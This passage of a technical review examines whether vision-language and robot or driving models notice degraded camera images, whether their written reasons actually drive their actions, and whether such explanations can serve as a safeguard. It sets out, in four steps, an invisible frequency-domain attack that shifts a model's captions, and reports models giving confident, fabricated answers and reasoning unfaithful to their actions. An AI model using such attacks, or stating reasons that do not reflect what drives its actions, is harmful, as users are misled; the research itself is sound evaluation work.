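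Most of the evidence comes from driving studies, in which researchers degrade pictures from a car's cameras, show them to VLMs, and ask questions about the road. None of the models below controlled a vehicle or a robot arm in these tests, so the results concern only what the models wrote.

### Correct answers from black pictures

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, a test built from 200 moments in nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. They wrote 1,261 questions about how nearby objects were moving, what the car should notice, what it should do next and how it was moving. They gave these questions to 12 VLMs available in 2024 (GPT-4o, nine open models and two models trained for driving). Each model answered with clean pictures, with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, and with completely black pictures, which left it only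 the question's text.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions that asked whether an object was turning left, going ahead or turning right. Random guessing would score 33%. For these questions, Xie and colleagues report results with black pictures only for models that scored above 33% with clean pictures.

| Model | Clean pictures | Black pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
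| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o got 118 of the 200 questions right with pictures and 119 without. The pictures should have given it an advantage, because the researchers, when choosing the questions, preferred scenes that GPT-4o could interpret correctly.

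A model can score well without a picture in two ways, the first of which is to pick the most common answer. In the data that DriveBench draws on, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement are "going straight". Xie's group chose its questions to balance the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still scored exactly 50% on the questions about objects, apparently by answering "going ahead" every time, so that must be the right answer to half of them.

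The second way is to use the question's wording. A typical question identifies the object by its camera and its position in the picture, such as the rear camera, 54% of the way across and 56% down. An object in the middle of the rear view is probably a car following in the same lane, so "going ahead" is a sensible guess. GPT-4o got 19 more questions right from black pictures than it would have by always answering "going ahead", which luck would not easily explain.

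The totals can't show whether GPT-4o also ignored the clean pictures. It may have got different questions right in the two conditions, with the pictures helping on some and misleading it on others. Comparing the answers question by question would settle this.

The last two models in the table did worse than random guessing. They probably often declined to answer or gave an answer that wasn't one of the options, and the scoring counted that as wrong. If so, they responded as a robot with a dead camera should. Qwen2-VL 72B also dropped from 49 to 6 points out of 100 on open questions about what the car should notice. Phi-3.5 fell from 45 to 5 on the same questions, although its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so a list of options may encourage guessing. Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs often make up plausible answers when they can't see. That seems right for GPT-4o, but it is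 too general for models that differ this much.

People responded to the corruptions very differently. They got 93.3% of the questions about objects right with clean pictures and, averaging the published figures, 61% with corrupted ones. In fog they scored 33.3%, no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 61.0% in fog, but it scored about the same with no picture at all, so it almost certainly doesn't see through fog better than people do. The human figures are rough because they come from only 15 scenes, and the 33.3% in fog represents 5 correct answers out of 15.

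### Why automatic scoring missed the problem

DriveBench also asked the models to explain their answers, and a separate model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored the explanations from 0 to 100. For multiple-choice questions, a correct answer earned 50 points. The other 50 were for recognising the object, locating it, taking account of conditions such as weather or sensor problems, and reasoning clearly.

The scoring model received the question, the correct answer, a short description of the object and the tested model's response, but not the image. Its scores therefore could not distinguish a description of the actual scene from an invented one that fit the same text.

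In one published example, Qwen2-VL 72B correctly answered "going ahead" for both a clean picture and a completely black one. Its explanation for the black picture referred to an object in the centre with no visible signs of turning, and didn't mention that the picture was black. Both responses scored 75, including 10 of the 15 points for awareness of conditions.

In another example, the model scored much higher with the black picture than with the clean one, although its advice was wrong both times. The correct action was to keep going at the same speed. With the clean picture, the model apparently mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign and recommended stopping, which scored 43. With the black picture, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and recommended slowing down or stopping, which scored 77. For accuracy, the scoring model gave the first response 10 out of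 40 and the second 30 out of 40.

Automatic scoring sometimes reflected the loss of information. When simulated data errors destroyed the part of the picture that showed the object, GPT-4o still guessed the object's movement correctly, but its explanation was vaguer and scored 80 instead of 100. Giving the scoring model more information also helped. One response scored 86 when the scoring model had only the correct answer and the marking scheme, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 with a description of the object as well.

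Scores based on shared words were more misleading. DriveLM, one of the two driving models, easily beat all the others on these scores because it had learned the format of the reference answers in training. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B did better when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the content. Evidence-3's high token accuracy may have the same cause.

A better check for any explanation is to run the model again with a black image. If it gives much the same explanation, the details didn't come from the camera. For Evidence-3, this would mean blacking out the image but leaving the three statistics in the instruction. If the messages stayed the same, the model would be restating the statistics.

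### What happens when the question mentions the corruption

Xie and colleagues tested in two ways whether the models were aware of corruptions. In the first, they mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects on a "snowy day", and measured how multiple-choice accuracy changed.

Accuracy usually fell when images were corrupted. GPT-4o lost about 8 percentage points on average over the 15 corruptions, with the largest losses for heavy video compression (14.3) and darkness (13.0). LLaVA-NeXT lost 19.6 points on average. The models also expressed more uncertainty, and in some responses they explained that the picture was too damaged to tell how the object was moving.

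A drop in accuracy can be an improvement if it happens because the model guesses less often. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 200 questions about foggy scenes and gets 120 right. If a mention of fog makes it decline to answer 40 of them, and it would have guessed 60% of those correctly too, it gives 24 fewer correct answers and 16 fewer wrong ones. Its accuracy over all 200 questions drops from 60% to 48%, but the user no longer receives 40 guesses that could be mistaken for observations.

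Xie's group takes the drop as a sign that the models are aware of the corruption, but the models may have relied on the question's wording instead. A model that reads "given the camera crash" may well reply that it can't see, whatever the camera shows. One could test this by mentioning snow in questions about clear pictures. A model that used the picture would answer normally, while one that relied on the wording would become just as cautious as before.

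The same doubt applies to Evidence-3, because the statistics in its instruction act much like the words "snowy day".

### What the models could name when asked

In the second test, the researchers directly asked each model which corruption the picture had. For failed cameras and lost frames, they asked how many cameras were affected. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Corruption family | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Qwen2-VL 72B |
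|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light (brightness, darkness, fog, snow, rain) | 57.2 | 69.7 | 61.6 | 59.8 |
| External (water splash, object on the lens) | 29.3 | 26.5 | 15.5 | 45.5 |
| Sensor (failed camera, lost frames, wrong colour saturation) | 44.3 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 52.3 |
| Motion (motion blur, zoom blur) | 34.3 | 71.3 | 79.8 | 58.3 |
| Transmission (bit errors, too few colours, heavy compression) | 36.8 | 10.2 | 15.5 | 44.8 |

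GPT-4o did best on weather, which people often mention in captions of ordinary photographs. It did worst on water and objects on the lens, the two problems in the table that a user could most easily fix by wiping the lens. The two driving models, DriveLM and Dolphins, were no better. DriveLM named the weather correctly 21.2% of the time, and Dolphins identified external corruptions 3.0% of the time.

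The published results don't include clean pictures with "no corruption" as the right answer, so they don't measure how often a model reports corruption in a clean picture. The paper also doesn't state how many options each question had. With four options, random guessing would score 25%, only slightly below GPT-4o's 29.3%.

LLaVA-1.5 is the clearest example of a model that can name a corruption without adjusting its answers to it. The 13B version identified motion corruptions 79.8% of the time, the best result of any model. But it answered "going ahead" whether the picture was clean, blurred or black, so its accuracy on the questions about objects was 50.0% in all 17 conditions. Mentioning the corruption in the question never changed its accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model was aware of the corruption but still answered from its learned defaults.

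The models may detect corruption less reliably than their naming scores suggest. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 did very well on weather and motion but very badly on transmission errors, where 10.2% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that tended to choose "motion blur" would produce a similar pattern. This is plausible because LLaVA-1.5 clearly tended to choose "going ahead". A table of the wrong names it gave for each corruption would show how much of its success came from such a tendency.

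### What the models volunteered

Xie and colleagues state that the models acknowledge corruptions only when directly prompted. They infer this by comparing answers to prompts that mention the corruption with answers to prompts that don't. They don't report how often the models mentioned a problem with the picture without being prompted. "Only" also seems too strong, since they describe GPT-4o as aware of the low light in one set of answers about a dark scene.

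The instructions may partly explain the lack of warnings. They told the models to act as driving assistants and focus on the type, condition and movement of objects, but didn't ask for comments on the picture itself. Adding "If the picture is degraded, describe the problem first" might produce far more warnings, and would be much easier than training a new model. A test of this change would have to measure how often the model mentions the right corruption in degraded pictures. It would also have to measure how often the model mentions corruption in clean pictures, because an instruction to look for problems could make the model invent them.

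Models sometimes treat a corruption as part of the scene instead of reporting it. When researchers used software to add motion blur to a picture, GPT-4o answered that the car was driving fast. The researchers believe the blur led it to that answer. The added blur was no evidence of speed, but the answer happened to be correct and scored 100 out of 100.

Something similar may have happened with simulated water drops on the lens. GPT-4o listed a wet road among the scene's important features and recommended caution. The road may have been wet, but if the drops prompted the remark, the model detected the alteration and wrongly attributed it to the road. That would be worse than not mentioning the drops at all, because the user gets a confident statement about the scene and no reason to check the camera.

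### Newer models and their confidence

A model could also become less confident when an image is degraded. If the system displayed that confidence, or stopped the robot when confidence dropped, the user would get a warning even if the model couldn't name the problem.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* with five newer models. Each had 10 billion parameters or fewer, because driving requires quick answers. Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B are general-purpose models. DriveFusionQA 4B is trained for questions about driving, and Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 10B is a VLA that can also answer questions.

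The study used four simulated corruptions: glare, fog, motion blur, and blurred patches that imitate something on the lens. The glare adds at least 255 to every colour value at its centre, which turns any surface there pure white, and it fades with distance. No information is left at the centre, so the most a model could correctly report is that it can't see that part of the picture.

The researchers used expected calibration error to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. This metric groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 30 points. The researchers also calculated an AUC, which here measures how well an uncertainty score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

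The table shows results for 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA-mini, which tests how well models count, identify and compare objects around the car. All figures are percentages, with the result on clean images first and under glare second.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
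| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA 4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

Qwen3.5's confidence seems to have hardly changed under glare, even though it got almost a third fewer questions right. If it was overconfident in every group of answers, which is likely with errors this large, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That gives 91.6% with clean pictures and 92.9% under glare. The same calculation for Gemma 4 gives 92.7% and 93.1%. A robot programmed to stop when such a model's confidence dropped would have kept going under glare.

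The uncertainty score, which takes into account how much the important parts of the picture contributed to an answer, was not much more helpful. For LLaVA-OneVision, it was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones under glare. Alpamayo's score improved slightly, but from a level already close to chance.

The other corruptions were milder, and Qwen3.5 still got 40.6% right in fog. On DrivingVQA, a set of French driving theory questions, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Many of those questions also require knowledge of driving rules, so the models may have handled the degraded pictures well or may not have needed them much. Testing the models with black pictures, as in DriveBench, would show which explanation is right.

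DriveBench, by Xie's group, suggests that models often fall back on the wording of the question when the picture is degraded. But Mammen and colleagues conclude that models still get some information from a corrupted picture, because the uncertainty score often remained better than chance. The 12.6-point fall in accuracy under glare is stronger evidence for this view, since accuracy couldn't fall that much if the model ignored the picture.

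The two findings are compatible, because "going ahead" is easier to guess from a question than the number of pedestrians behind a car. A model may rely on the question's wording when that is enough to guess the answer, and use the image otherwise. DriveFusionQA's accuracy rose slightly under all four corruptions on NuScenes-QA-mini, so it may fit DriveBench's account better than the other models do.

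Mammen's group also tried to improve a model's answers by strengthening the parts of the picture it was already attending to. For Alpamayo, this raised accuracy on DrivingVQA by 6.7 to 7.8 points, but by all three measures the group used, the model's confidence became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

The corruptions in this study follow the Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB), published earlier in 2026. USB covers 20 kinds of alteration in light, weather, obstruction and sensor reliability, in driving scenes that are less orderly than those in most tests. According to Mammen's group, USB scores the quality of a model's reasoning as well as its decisions, and shows that models can give plausible answers when the image is degraded. Plausible reasoning is weak evidence that a model has noticed a problem, for the same reason that automatic scoring failed in DriveBench.

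Some evidence on larger models comes from DistortBench, where GPT-5.4 answered about half of the questions correctly. The benchmark's pictures and questions differ too much from DriveBench's to show whether GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4o. Its questions also reveal that something is wrong with the image, as in DriveBench's second test. Mammen's group didn't ask its models to name corruptions, so neither study shows how often a 2026 model would mention one unprompted.

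### Alterations that people can't see

A user who looks at the picture can correct a model that fails to mention fog or glare, but not one that fails to mention an imperceptible alteration.

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, altered pictures in this way to change the captions that VLMs wrote for them. Their method has four steps:

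1. The program takes the picture's Fourier transform, adds noise to some of the waves in a narrow middle band, covering 2% of the frequency range, and turns the result back into a picture.
2. It makes ten versions with different noise and has the VLM write a caption for each.
3. CLIP turns the captions into embeddings, and the program keeps the picture whose caption is furthest in meaning from the original one.
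4. It repeats this up to five times, or until the similarity between the captions falls below 0.5.

The attacker needs only the model's captions, not access to its internals. The altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person, even when enlarged six times.

The attack changed Qwen2-VL 7B's captions moderately. A score of 0 means that the new caption has the same embedding as the old one, and the attack's target was at least 0.5. The average scores for ten image datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. For COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the average was 0.15, and the captions became about six tokens shorter. The attack also affected smaller Qwen models and two versions of BLIP-2, an older VLM.

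Some of this drift may be ordinary variation, since a VLM can describe the same picture in several ways. Captioning each unaltered picture a second time would give a baseline for that variation. Alterations aimed at a different task also changed the captions of real photographs, by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.17 for alterations aimed at captions. Much of the effect may therefore come from adding almost any noise of this kind and choosing among the results.

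Altering an image did not consistently make its caption more or less detailed. Captions for everyday photographs tended to lose detail, while those for computer-generated fantasy scenes gained a little. In one example, an altered picture of a robot got a much more detailed caption than the original. A user therefore can't assume that a picture is intact because its description is full and fluent.

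In their other experiment, Vice and colleagues had the model rate how real a picture was on a ten-point scale, and used high-frequency noise to push the rating in the wrong direction. The average rating for COCO photographs fell from 9.2 to 8.5, but the share that the model classed as real hardly changed, from 91.6% to 91.0%. That share fell much further for the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, from 89.0% to 71.5%. The researchers describe the method as a reliable way to manipulate a model's predictions, but these figures only partly support that claim. They do show that invisible noise can shift a model's rating of a picture without making the model class it as fake.

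Neither task requires the VLM to judge whether someone has altered the picture, so the experiments don't measure whether it could detect this if asked. An attacker could also use the same search against the explanation, by keeping the version of the picture that the VLM describes as normal instead of the one with the most different caption.

A model's internal response may contain signs of an attack that are missing from its answer. Zhang's PIP detector, for example, found most attacked images by using a VLM's attention and not its answer. To warn the user, a robot would need a separate detector, such as PIP, and a way to put its result into words. Evidence-3 has both, and its measure of fine detail might respond to Vice's noise, depending on the strength of the noise and on the cut-off between low and high frequencies, which is unpublished.

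## Whether the stated effect is what changed the robot's action

Suppose the greenhouse arm picks an unripe tomato and displays "A hue shift made me pick the wrong fruit." If that is true, undoing only the hue shift should make the arm pick the ripe tomato. If it still picks the unripe one, something else probably caused the error.

### Restoring one alteration at a time

Take an image with both a hue shift and noise. In this made-up example, the model produces three movements:

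- **Clean image:** a = [0.30, 0.10, −0.20, 0, 0, 0, 1]
- **Altered image:** a′ = [0.30, −0.30, −0.20, 0, 0, 0, 1]
- **Hue restored, noise left in:** a_hue = [0.30, 0.02, −0.20, 0, 0, 0, 1]

The ripe tomato is on the left and the unripe one on the right, so only the second number, the sideways movement, changes. The two alterations together moved it by 0.40. With the hue restored, it is 0.08 away from its clean value. The share of the change that disappeared is

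1 − ‖a_hue − a‖ / ‖a′ − a‖ = 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 80%

where ‖ ‖ is the size of the difference between two movements. The hue shift did most of the harm, so the message is right. If the sideways movement had been −0.28 with the hue restored, the share would have been 5%, and the noise would have been the likelier cause.

A difference of 0.08 can still make the hand miss, so the tester should also let the arm finish the task. Some models, including π0.5, start each movement from random numbers, so the tester has to use the same numbers in every run.

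Undoing one alteration can also mislead the tester when either alteration alone is enough to cause the mistake. If the noise alone would send the arm to the unripe tomato, undoing the hue shift changes nothing, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the shift was harmless. Adding only the hue shift to the clean image would show that it causes the mistake too.

Kim's group could cover all these cases in its simulator by running Evidence-3 with all eight combinations of each image's three alterations. At OpenVLA-OFT's speed of 0.07 seconds per run, 1,000 images would take less than ten minutes. The three statistics in the instruction would have to stay the same throughout. Otherwise, restoring the hue would also change the text, and either change could affect the movement.

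### When there is no clean image

A working robot has no reference image, so a program has to estimate how far the hue has shifted before it can undo the shift. The tomato pixel in the earlier example shifted by 42°, from a hue of 90° to 48°. If the program estimates 30°, the restored pixel has a hue of 78°, and the arm may still pick the wrong fruit. The tester then can't tell whether the message was false or the restoration was poor. Also, no program can recover the information lost when a colour value reached its maximum.

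A worse error occurs if the explanation describes a hue shift that isn't there, because "undoing" it adds a real shift to a normal image. This may well change the arm's movement, and the test then seems to confirm a false explanation. The estimate of the shift should therefore come from something other than the explanation, such as a white card in view or a recent frame. The extra run is fast enough to do before the arm moves.

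### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Some robot models write out their reasoning before they act (chain-of-thought reasoning), so a tester can change that reasoning as well as the image. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can improve performance without being faithful. For example, learning to describe roads might make a model better at driving even if its descriptions play no part in its decisions.

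Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and the name of a manoeuvre, and then produces a path. They define faithfulness by what happens when someone overwrites one of these steps:

p(a | do(z_k = z′_k), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z_K)]

Here a is the path, o is the image, z_<k is the text before step k, and z_K is the last written step. The notation do(z_k = z′_k) means replacing step k with different text, and E is the average over the steps the model writes after the replacement. The new text must determine the path, and the image must not influence the path in any other way. For example, if someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the road looks like.

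This definition is too strict for a robot arm. "Pick the ripe tomato" doesn't give the tomato's position to the nearest millimetre, so an arm that relied only on the sentence would miss. For the greenhouse message, a weaker condition would be enough, that changing the stated reason changes which fruit the arm chooses, even if the image still guides the hand.

Foutter and colleagues consider this kind of test impractical as a training goal, so they check whether the words match the path. This check can detect a car that outputs "slow down" and then speeds up, but it can't show why a car slowed. A car might output "slowing for the cyclist" but slow down only because cars in its training data usually slowed at that kind of junction. The words and the path would still match, and the only way to find out would be to remove the cyclist and see whether the car still slowed.

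They also argue, less convincingly, that a faithful model's scene description must match the image. A model that brakes for a shadow it has mistaken for a cyclist can still report its decision correctly.

### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 driving samples to find out whether driving and reasoning improve together. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the real driver's.

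Steering improved most reliably when the later version also had the better explanation. However, it often improved when both explanations were equally wrong, and sometimes when the earlier version's explanation was better. When the two explanations were of similar quality, speed control improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene. This suggests that the path doesn't depend much on the words, but doesn't prove it, because nobody tested whether changing the words changes the path.

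### Training a model to be consistent

The group then built Pinocchio, a model that checks five links for consistency: image to scene description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification to path. They trained it on 40,000 examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 of these examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio's accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training was 87%.

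Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model using both Pinocchio's verdicts and path accuracy as rewards. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links were consistent in 61.4% of this model's answers, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for matching expert reasoning and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. Foutter and colleagues report these percentage-point differences as improvements in faithfulness of 4% and 18%. The Pinocchio-trained model's path error was about 4% higher than that of the model rewarded only for accurate paths.

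Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged these results, so part of the gain may just be better agreement with Gemini. The scores also measure consistency, which the group itself argues is not enough for faithfulness.

The group's test with edited images comes closer to testing whether the stated effect is what changed the action. Gemini added a hazard, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a vehicle coming the wrong way, to each of 66 German scenes. Each hazard was supposed to change both the reasoning and the path. Gemini then judged whether the reasoning suited the hazard, whether the path did, and whether the reasoning correctly explained the path. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of scenes. Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes rather than 66.

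| Model | Words responded | Path responded | Words explained the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Rewarded for matching expert reasoning | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Rewarded only for accurate paths | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

Foutter and colleagues describe their Pinocchio-trained model as 1.6 times better than Alpamayo on the last measure, but the difference is five scenes to three, which could easily be chance. A more useful result is that the model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its words correctly explained why in only five of them. If its explanations had been unrelated to its path, about four scenes would still have had both a correct explanation and a path that responded. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so they may do better with real hazards.

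### Changing the words to see whether the action follows

Other groups have changed a model's written reasoning directly, and some found very large effects. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), replacing a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, without changing the image, cut its F1 score for navigation from 72.14% to 11.84%. The words clearly influenced the decision, although the incorrect text may well have named the wrong direction, in which case the model only had to copy it.

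Lin and colleagues also measure how much a model's decision depends on the image and on the written reasoning. For the image, they take the logarithm of the probability of the correct decision with the real picture and subtract the logarithm of that probability with a black picture. If the probability is 0.8 with the real picture and 0.2 with the black one, the image contributes ln(0.8) − ln(0.2), or about 1.39. For the reasoning, they make the same comparison, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. A result near zero means the model didn't use the reasoning, and a negative result means the reasoning made the correct decision less likely.

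They then trained models to decide first and explain afterwards, which improved performance in both driving and robot manipulation. An explanation produced after the decision can't influence the action it describes. It might still be accurate, but changing its words can't test this. The same probably applies to Evidence-3, which seems to produce its movements and its explanation in parallel, so testing its explanations would require changing the image.

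In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes its reasoning before every ten actions. They swapped object names in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". All ten tasks took place in the same simulated scene, so the picture alone didn't show which task to do. Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

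| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3 |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5 |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3 |

Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points even though the instruction was still wrong, and it helped in all ten tasks. This is good evidence that the model uses its reasoning. But success stayed 38 points below normal, while the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. Inserting the text also duplicated the markers around the reasoning, which may have had some effect of its own. The duplicate markers don't contain the name of any object, so they can't have indicated which task to do.

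The effect was much smaller in three other groups of tasks, where the image contained more information about the task. Putting the wrong objects in the reasoning lowered success there by 3.2 to 6.2 points. A message about a hue shift mostly repeats information already in the image, so changing the message might have little effect on the arm, even in a model that does use its reasoning.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with the same robot model. Across 100 simulated attempts, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. When they reversed the intended action in its reasoning, for example from "grasp" to "release", it succeeded 91% of the time. The changes affected the arm but didn't push it in the direction the words described. The gripper's commands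 differed in 19% to 27% of the edited steps.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Trinh's group saw its largest effect when the instruction was wrong and only the reasoning named the right object. Karnik's group left the instruction correct, so the model could follow it and act correctly despite bad reasoning. Karnik's group also couldn't have reliably detected a loss of 3 to 6 points with 100 attempts.

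Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched DeepThinkVLA's text. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in 76.1%. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the arm may have to reach a pot before grasping it. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way, and when the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

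The main experiment used TRUST, a program that predicts whether unfinished reasoning will be wrong and steers the model towards better words. According to an AI judge, TRUST raised the share of correct statements about what DeepThinkVLA's gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%. The arm's success rate over 1,509 attempts hardly changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. So a robot's descriptions of its situation can become much more accurate without its actions improving.

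Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning did affect its driving. In one scene, it had planned to drive through a junction because the light for going straight was green, although the arrow for its left turn was yellow. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with text about the yellow arrow, it slowed to a stop. On difficult clips, it wrote more than twice as many statements about braking with TRUST, and the total slowing after those statements almost tripled.

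Collisions fell from 46 to 32 on the 300 clips where the unsteered car had strayed furthest from the real driver's path. Because these clips were chosen for the car's poor driving, some improvement on a second attempt was likely anyway. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because choosing the best of four unsteered explanations left collisions at 46. Over all 888 clips, the fall was too small to rule out chance.

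### Changing one part of the image

Research published in November 2026 found that an altered image can change a vision-language-action (VLA) model's action while its written rationale stays identical. Tests that change the image and measure only the robot's movement can detect such cases because they don't use the text.

*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find which parts of an image influence a robot's movements. It blurs a random selection of image patches, runs the model again and measures how much the movement changes. After 100 selections, it scores each patch by how much the movement changed when that patch was blurred. If blurring a sticker changes the arm's movement a lot and blurring the tomato hardly changes it, a message that attributes the robot's changed action to the tomato's colour is probably wrong.

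The researchers also calculate a nuisance mass ratio, the share of the most influential patches that lie in irrelevant areas, such as the background or reflections. If eight of the 20 most influential patches show the wall, the ratio is 40%. The researchers tested π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, with 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds. Tasks with a higher ratio tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77.

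That correlation is strong, but it is the strongest of five that the group calculated using different definitions of "most influential". The 41 tasks also include familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Unfamiliar tasks might make the model rely more on the background and also fail more often, without one causing the other.

In another test, the researchers changed the background's texture, or moved or covered parts of it, in 1,000 recorded runs. Larger changes in the influence map tended to go with larger changes in movement, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. The correlations were lower, at 0.49 to 0.64, for maps of the model's attention, which many researchers use to explain its behaviour.

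The method takes 5.18 seconds per image, against 0.079 seconds for a normal run of the model, so it is useful for investigating a failure afterwards but too slow for checking every message. A more serious weakness, for hue shifts, is that blurring removes detail but mostly preserves a patch's average colour. If the arm chose an unripe tomato because it looked orange, blurring the tomato might not change the arm's choice. A better test would restore the normal hue in one region at a time, first on the tomato and then on the background.

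*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) changes both the image and the connections inside the model. Its "attention knockout" test blocks the movement-producing part of the model from using either the image or the text. The table shows success rates in percent for four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 200 attempts each.

| Model | Blocked input | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
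| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 hardly needs direct access to the text while it produces movements, except in LIBERO-10, where most tasks have two parts. The text can still influence it earlier, when the model combines the image with the instruction. OpenVLA fails completely without the text. However, its text includes fixed prompt words as well as the instruction, so this doesn't prove that the instruction's meaning was what it needed.

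The size of the drop in success after a knockout isn't a reliable measure of how much a model normally depends on an input, because a knockout puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 failed every time when the researchers stopped it from combining image and text at the earlier stage, and it succeeded 39.0% of the time when they blocked the text later. Yet it succeeded 71.5% of the time when they did both. Shi and colleagues warn against treating knockout failures as equivalent to natural ones.

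Their tests on the image itself are easier to interpret. When they replaced the target object with background, average success fell by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 60 for OpenVLA-OFT. For the original OpenVLA, success fell by 48 points when they removed the target, but by 69 when they removed the robot's arm from the image. Hiding the background also lowered success for every model they tested. A message that mentions only the fruit could therefore leave out the real problem if glare has hidden the arm.

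A knockout that blocks only the three statistics in Evidence-3's instruction could also help show whether they affect the movement or just the explanation.

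## Using the explanations as a safeguard

An explanation can correctly identify what changed a robot's action and still protect nobody, because someone has to read it and respond correctly in time. The argument that explanations make robots safer depends on five premises:

1. The system detects the alteration.
2. It describes the alteration correctly, including the cause if the remedy depends on it.
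3. The message arrives before the robot does any harm.
4. The user understands the message and acts on it.
5. An attacker can't control the words.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold. The message would then protect the user in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases. An alarm that stops the arm automatically depends only on detection and speed, so it would work in 0.9², or 81%, of cases. Whatever the actual numbers, each extra premise can only lower the success rate. However, the arm can't go back to picking tomatoes until someone finds the fault, and an explanation might help them find it.

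### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a greenhouse camera sends 10 frames per second for an eight-hour shift, which makes 288,000 frames. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 288 false alarms. If there is also one attack that lasts 50 frames, or five seconds, and the detector catches 95% of them, it raises about 48 true alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

48 / (48 + 288) = 14%

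At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the worker would get a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The lowest rate that Horiba's group reported for its patch detector was 0.4%, which would produce about 1,150 false alarms per shift, and only about 4% of all alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one frame in about 6,000.

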